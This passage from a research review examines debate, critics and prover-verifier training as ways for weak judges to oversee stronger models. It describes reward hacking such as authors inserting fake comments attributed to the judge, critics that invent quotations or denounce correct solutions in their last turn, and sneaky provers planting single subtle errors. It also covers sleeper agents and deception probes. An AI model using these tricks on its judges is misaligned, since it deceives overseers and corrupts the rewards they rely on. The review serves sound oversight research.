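Kenton and colleagues used model judges to compare consultants that chose which answer to defend with consultants that were assigned one. Judges did about equally well in both cases when the answer was right, but when it was wrong they did worse if the consultant had chosen it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, whereas assigned wrong answers are spread over easy and hard questions alike.

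The same would be true, to a greater degree, of a model that chose when to deceive. Suppose a judge accepts a wrong answer 90% of the time on 20 hard questions and 15% of the time on 80 easy ones. A model told to defend the wrong answer to every question would fool the judge 30% of the time, while a model that lied only on the hard questions would succeed with 90% of its lies. An experiment using the first model would therefore make the same judge look three times harder to fool.

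In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, however, a model that chose the wrong answer did so by mistake, not to deceive. From sessions in which the model was assigned a side, the team selected those where that side happened to match the answer it gave on its own. They didn't run new sessions in which the model picked a side. The comparison therefore shows that a model's sincere errors are more persuasive than errors it is told to defend. It doesn't test a model that knows the right answer and argues for another.

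*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how a model's beliefs affect its persuasiveness. The study used moral dilemmas and contested questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers asked four models for their views five times per question, reworded the questions, and dropped any that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145 of 300. The models then argued both sides, and another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

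All four models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. Carro and colleagues read this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, in a debate between copies of a model, the copy arguing for the truth would have an advantage when the model is lying, because that copy believes its case, but a disadvantage when the model is honestly mistaken, because it doesn't. Debate would therefore be better at catching deliberate deception than sincere mistakes.

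The evidence for this is weak, though. The judge chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, whoever was arguing, so its own opinions probably decided many debates. If the debaters share those opinions, which is plausible for commercial chatbots with similar training, a model defending its own view will often be defending the judge's view too, and would win more often without arguing any better.

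This would also explain an odd result in the same study. When GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model without knowing which side the model favoured, it rated arguments *against* the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that models argue badly for things they don't believe. Testing human judges whose opinions had been measured beforehand would help separate the explanations.

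Before some debates, the team described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model and let the model pick a side. The models often switched from their own view to the one the judge seemed to prefer, but rarely changed sides without a description of the judge. A model that picks its answer to suit the judge could mislead without setting out to defend a falsehood, which is closer to misleading by selection than to lying under orders.

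Honesty training is another reason to doubt that a model told to mislead is a good stand-in for one that misleads of its own accord. Kenton and colleagues note that developers had trained their debaters to be honest, among other things, which may have made them poor at defending wrong answers. They suggest repeating the experiments with models trained only to be helpful. Judges may therefore do worse against a model willing to mislead than results with ordinary models suggest.

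In a test by Wen and colleagues, a method for detecting deliberate deception didn't work on misleading by selection. The method was a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Earlier researchers had used one on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It distinguished the flawed programs from the others almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues tried a similar but improved probe on the model they had trained to write programs, and it did little better than chance.

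One possible reason is that a sleeper agent is in a distinctive state when its trigger appears, whereas a model that has learned to write programs that pass simple tests may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong. Critiques and debates don't have this weakness because they address the output, not the model's reasons for writing it. They still need a critic that can find the flaw and will report it.

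### The stand-ins compared

In the table, the results from Kenton and colleagues and from Carro and colleagues' 2025 study come from model judges, and the other results come from people.

| Origin of the wrong output | Stand-in | Finding | What the stand-in leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Wrong answers that a model chose itself (Kenton and colleagues) | Judges caught them much more often with debate than with consultancy | Human judges |
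| Honest mistake | Wrong solutions to very hard programming problems (McAleese and colleagues) | Critiques gave no significant help | Critics with more computation or different blind spots |
| Honest mistake or misleading by selection | Natural bugs in ChatGPT's code (McAleese and colleagues) | Contractors preferred the critic's critiques to a person's 62.8% of the time | Bugs that no rater had caught |
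| Misleading by selection | Small models after RLHF (Wen and colleagues) | Raters approved 18 to 24 points more of the wrong outputs | Any help for the raters, longer time limits and larger models |
| Deliberately misleading | Summaries that people wrote to mislead (Saunders and colleagues) | Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without | An author that shares its goal with the critic |
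| Deliberately misleading | Bugs that contractors planted (McAleese and colleagues) | Contractors preferred the critic's critiques to a person's more than 80% of the time | Flaws that are hard to locate or describe, and an author that shares its goal with the critic |
| Deliberately misleading | Orders to defend a wrong answer (Kenton and colleagues) | Consultants fooled judges less often than with wrong answers they had chosen | A model that chooses when to deceive and has no training in honesty |
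| Deliberately misleading | Arguing against the model's own view (Carro and colleagues, 2025) | Models were less persuasive | Questions with right answers, and judges without strong opinions of their own |

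## Does the help survive when models are trained on assisted judgments?

No published study appears to have trained a model on the verdicts of people who had read a debate or a critique, so the evidence comes almost entirely from studies with model judges. In the best of these, a model's accuracy collapsed when it trained against the judge alone, but not when it trained with a critic. The critics also learned to exploit the judge, though, and good results required restricting them.

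### Why training finds weaknesses that a test misses

Most of the human experiments described so far tested judges on models that had not been trained on those judges' verdicts. Once a developer uses the verdicts as rewards, the evaluated model gradually learns what sways the judge, and so does the critic if the developer trains it too.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a certain kind of question are correct, 39% are ordinary mistakes, and 1% are wrong answers with a trick that always convinces the judge, such as a false claim that an expert has checked the result. The judge approves 85% of the correct answers and 20% of the ordinary mistakes. In a one-off test, the judge would be right 82% of the time, and the trick would barely show up in the results.

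Suppose each round of training makes every kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often the judge approves it.

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Wrong answers with the trick | Answers the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 60% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% | 85% |
| 20 | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| 40 | 8% | 92% | 99% |

Training improves the model at first by removing its ordinary mistakes. The model then uses the trick more and more, because it wins approval slightly more often than a correct answer does. Researchers call this reward hacking. Approval rises throughout, so a developer without an answer key couldn't tell that training should have stopped at round 4.

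A critic can prevent this without exposing the trick every time. If it exposes the trick in one case out of five, the judge approves only 80% of the answers that use it, compared with 85% of correct ones, so training eliminates the trick. But if the critic also persuades the judge to reject many correct answers, training may still favor the trick.

### The first debaters trained by self-play

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reported the first success in 2024. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and they argued about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the team had fine-tuned on the human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues.

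At each turn, the model in training wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The software played out the rest of the debate from each one, and the judge's final confidence in that side became the speech's score. Training then made the higher-scoring speech more likely, and never used the right answers as a reward.

The fully trained debater won an estimated 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this stage of training. The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained debater debated each other than when two copies of the untrained version did. The team also trained consultants, which had no opponent. The judge sided with them about half the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

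After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultant quoted less and repeated itself, though the drop in quotations was barely significant. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which they had never trained against (the correlation between the two sets of win rates was 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

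Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant and 77% with a debate. Most of that nine-point gap came from hearing both sides. Accuracy was 72% when the team averaged the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants arguing opposite sides, and 75% when the judge read both consultants together. One-turn debates, which allowed no rebuttal, worked as well as two-turn debates.

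### When a critic gives a better reward

Researchers can study the question with less compute by measuring how accurate the rewards would be, without training a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) did this with model judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline, open consultancy, had the solution's author but no critic.

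The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

In the successful pairings, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could by reading the solution alone. In the unsuccessful ones, the two were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to gain from listening to the critic. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage wasn't enough on its own.

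The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In the successful pairings, judges usually worked through the solution themselves with or without a critic. But one of the unsuccessful judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, worked through it in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the disagreement instead. Human raters make a similar mistake when they stop checking after an assistant gives its opinion.

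Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is the more valuable kind of improvement for training. But five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain in one of them fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the team gave the judge a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that better rewards in a one-off test don't guarantee that a model trained on them will improve.

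### Training the author and the critic together

Two teams tested this directly in 2026, both on mathematics problems with model judges. In a small project posted on an AI safety forum, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters learned to play both author and critic, and a much weaker Llama model was the judge. The author's solutions became more accurate. With this judge, training with a critic worked better than training without one but worse than training on the answer key.

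But after about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject far more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language. In a version with more turns, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its last message, when the author could no longer reply.

The author kept improving while the judge got worse, probably because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. If the critic gets the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones, the judge's verdicts are nearly useless for deciding whether to accept a solution, but a correct solution still earns five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The published curves come from a single random seed, so they are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

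Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, describes a larger experiment in which a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash again played both author and critic. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the author, the author's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

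The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, without a critic. As an approximate upper limit, the researchers also trained a model directly on the answer key, which they otherwise used only to measure accuracy. At their best, the models solved the following shares of problems they hadn't trained on:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 72.6% |
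| Model judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, though that is only 2 percentage points. More importantly, with a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for the rest of training, whereas without one it fell after the peak while the reward kept rising, as in the example with the trick.

Without a critic, the author learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, these behaviours didn't develop, although the author still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

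The results come from three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with the answer key. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that the critic raised peak accuracy, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Accuracy stopped improving about 40% of the way through training with a critic, and the researchers don't know why it didn't get closer to the accuracy reached with the answer key. One clue comes from a side experiment in which they trained only the critic, using the answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model could therefore learn to recognise many errors but had trouble persuading the judge, perhaps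 because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

### What the critic learned to do

In preliminary runs of the DeepMind experiment without the word limits, the critics wrote longer messages and won almost every debate, and the author's accuracy collapsed. The limits prevented the collapse but didn't make the critics honest. Some critiques identified steps that the author had skipped. Others raised trivial ambiguities in the problem, and some claimed in bold type and capital letters that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

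Instructions to be honest lost their effect during training because the reward favoured winning. One prompt told the critic that its first duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic told to make the strongest possible case against the solution.

The researchers told some author models to give wrong answers, but training taught them to solve the problems correctly because correct solutions were easier to defend. The researchers call this a mild test, since a model that has learned to mislead may be harder to correct than one that was only told to.

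The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the author had misread the problem. Letting the author reply restored much of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to that of a normal judge with a critic. A reply had given no advantage with the normal judge, which matches the one-off tests by Elasky and colleagues. An author's right of reply may therefore matter mainly when the judge is weak and the critic has trained against that judge.

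In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers say they mostly don't mind if the critic lies, because they plan to discard it after training and keep only the author's first response. The critic's job is therefore to put as much pressure on the author as possible. This reasoning doesn't apply to the assistants in the rest of this report, because a person who reads a critique before deciding whether to approve an answer needs the critique to be true. A critic trained this way would be a bad assistant for that person.

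Developers might avoid the problem by leaving the critic untrained, but the evidence conflicts. The DeepMind researchers tried critics that didn't learn during training and found them no better than no critic. Another forum post from 2026 reported that a fixed critic helped about as much as one that improved alongside the author. That experiment imitated training with best-of-N sampling and used models as judges.

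*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that when models learn through debate, small amounts of noise in the judge's feedback may cause disproportionately large losses in accuracy, and that making the debaters opponents can work less well than having them cooperate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou implemented the prover-estimator protocol with reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks. Although they matched the rewards carefully to the theory, they still describe their study as one of misaligned incentives.

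### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

A developer can train the evaluated model to write answers that are easier to check, instead of giving the judge a critic. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, then tested the results on people.

When a model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several times over and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They could do this reliably for solutions the model wrote before the training, but were slower and less accurate on those it wrote afterwards, especially for problems the model often got wrong.

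The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier about a thousandth of its size. The prover's instructions gave it either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. The team knew the right answer to every problem, so it could always tell whether a solution was correct.

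In each training round, the verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the starting model and from provers in earlier rounds. The prover then trained against this verifier until its sneaky solutions were as convincing as its helpful ones. In the next round, a new verifier learned from a mixture that included those sneaky solutions, which made it harder to fool.

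The sneaky prover's early mistakes were obvious, and some of its solutions were nonsense. Its later solutions usually had a single flaw. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky solution adds up the rooms correctly but divides 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875. This is its only error, and it raises the number of gallons from three to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

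In the main human experiment, 75 contractors gave 15,983 verdicts on solutions from the helpful prover, the starting model and the model trained only for correct answers. Each had 45 seconds per solution, saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and never learned whether a verdict was correct. The team left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

Contractors became faster and more accurate as the helpful prover went through more rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and it solved substantially more problems. However, it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. The gap might be smaller if one model solved the problem and another wrote up the solution, but they didn't try this.

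The paper's abstract also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This finding is much weaker than the one about the helpful prover, though if it holds, it is important evidence that a model trained to fool a small verifier also learns to fool people. It comes from an earlier pilot with only ten contractors, who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results, as the researchers point out.

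The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and the solutions became hard to check when it was as large as the prover. This could be due to the training settings, but a verifier may also need to be strong enough to follow the solutions and different enough from the prover that the prover can't easily predict its mistakes.

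The contractors never influenced the training, and none of them had a critic's help. The experiment therefore shows that training the prover to write solutions that were clear to a small model also made them clearer to people, but it doesn't show what would happen if the prover were trained for as long to convince the contractors.

### From model judges to human ones

These experiments were possible because math problems have right answers, but that also limits how far the results apply to tasks that need human raters. Kirchner and colleagues used the answers in training, so their method can't be applied directly where the answers aren't known. They hope that a model trained to be clear on checkable problems would also be clear on others, but haven't tested this. In the DeepMind study, the judge could often work out the answer itself. A judge can't calculate which of two research plans is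 better, and the researchers expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to spot in such cases.

The gap in ability between judge and model was also small. The DeepMind judge solved 66.7% of the new problems by itself, and the best author trained with a critic solved 74.7%. The judge and author had similar designs and training. A person overseeing a model far better than any human at the task might miss errors of a completely different kind.

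People would probably resist some of the tricks that worked on model judges. A rater would notice if nearly every solution contained a comment written as if it came from the rater. Carro and colleagues found that people gained more from reading debates than most model judges did. But people can be misled in other ways, including by the persuasive styles that Liu and colleagues tested, and Wen and colleagues showed that ordinary RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to people.

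Training needs more verdicts than people can easily give. The forum project ran 512 debates at each training step, so 100 steps needed about 51,000 verdicts. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than 8,500 hours for one small run. Developers would probably have to train a model to imitate aided human judgments, as Arnesen and colleagues did when they fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts. The evaluated model would then learn what persuades the imitation, which may have weaknesses that the people it copies do not.

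The DeepMind researchers don't expect people to judge individual outputs in this kind of training, partly because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens. Instead, they expect people to design the rules of the debate, audit its results and change the protocol when it fails.
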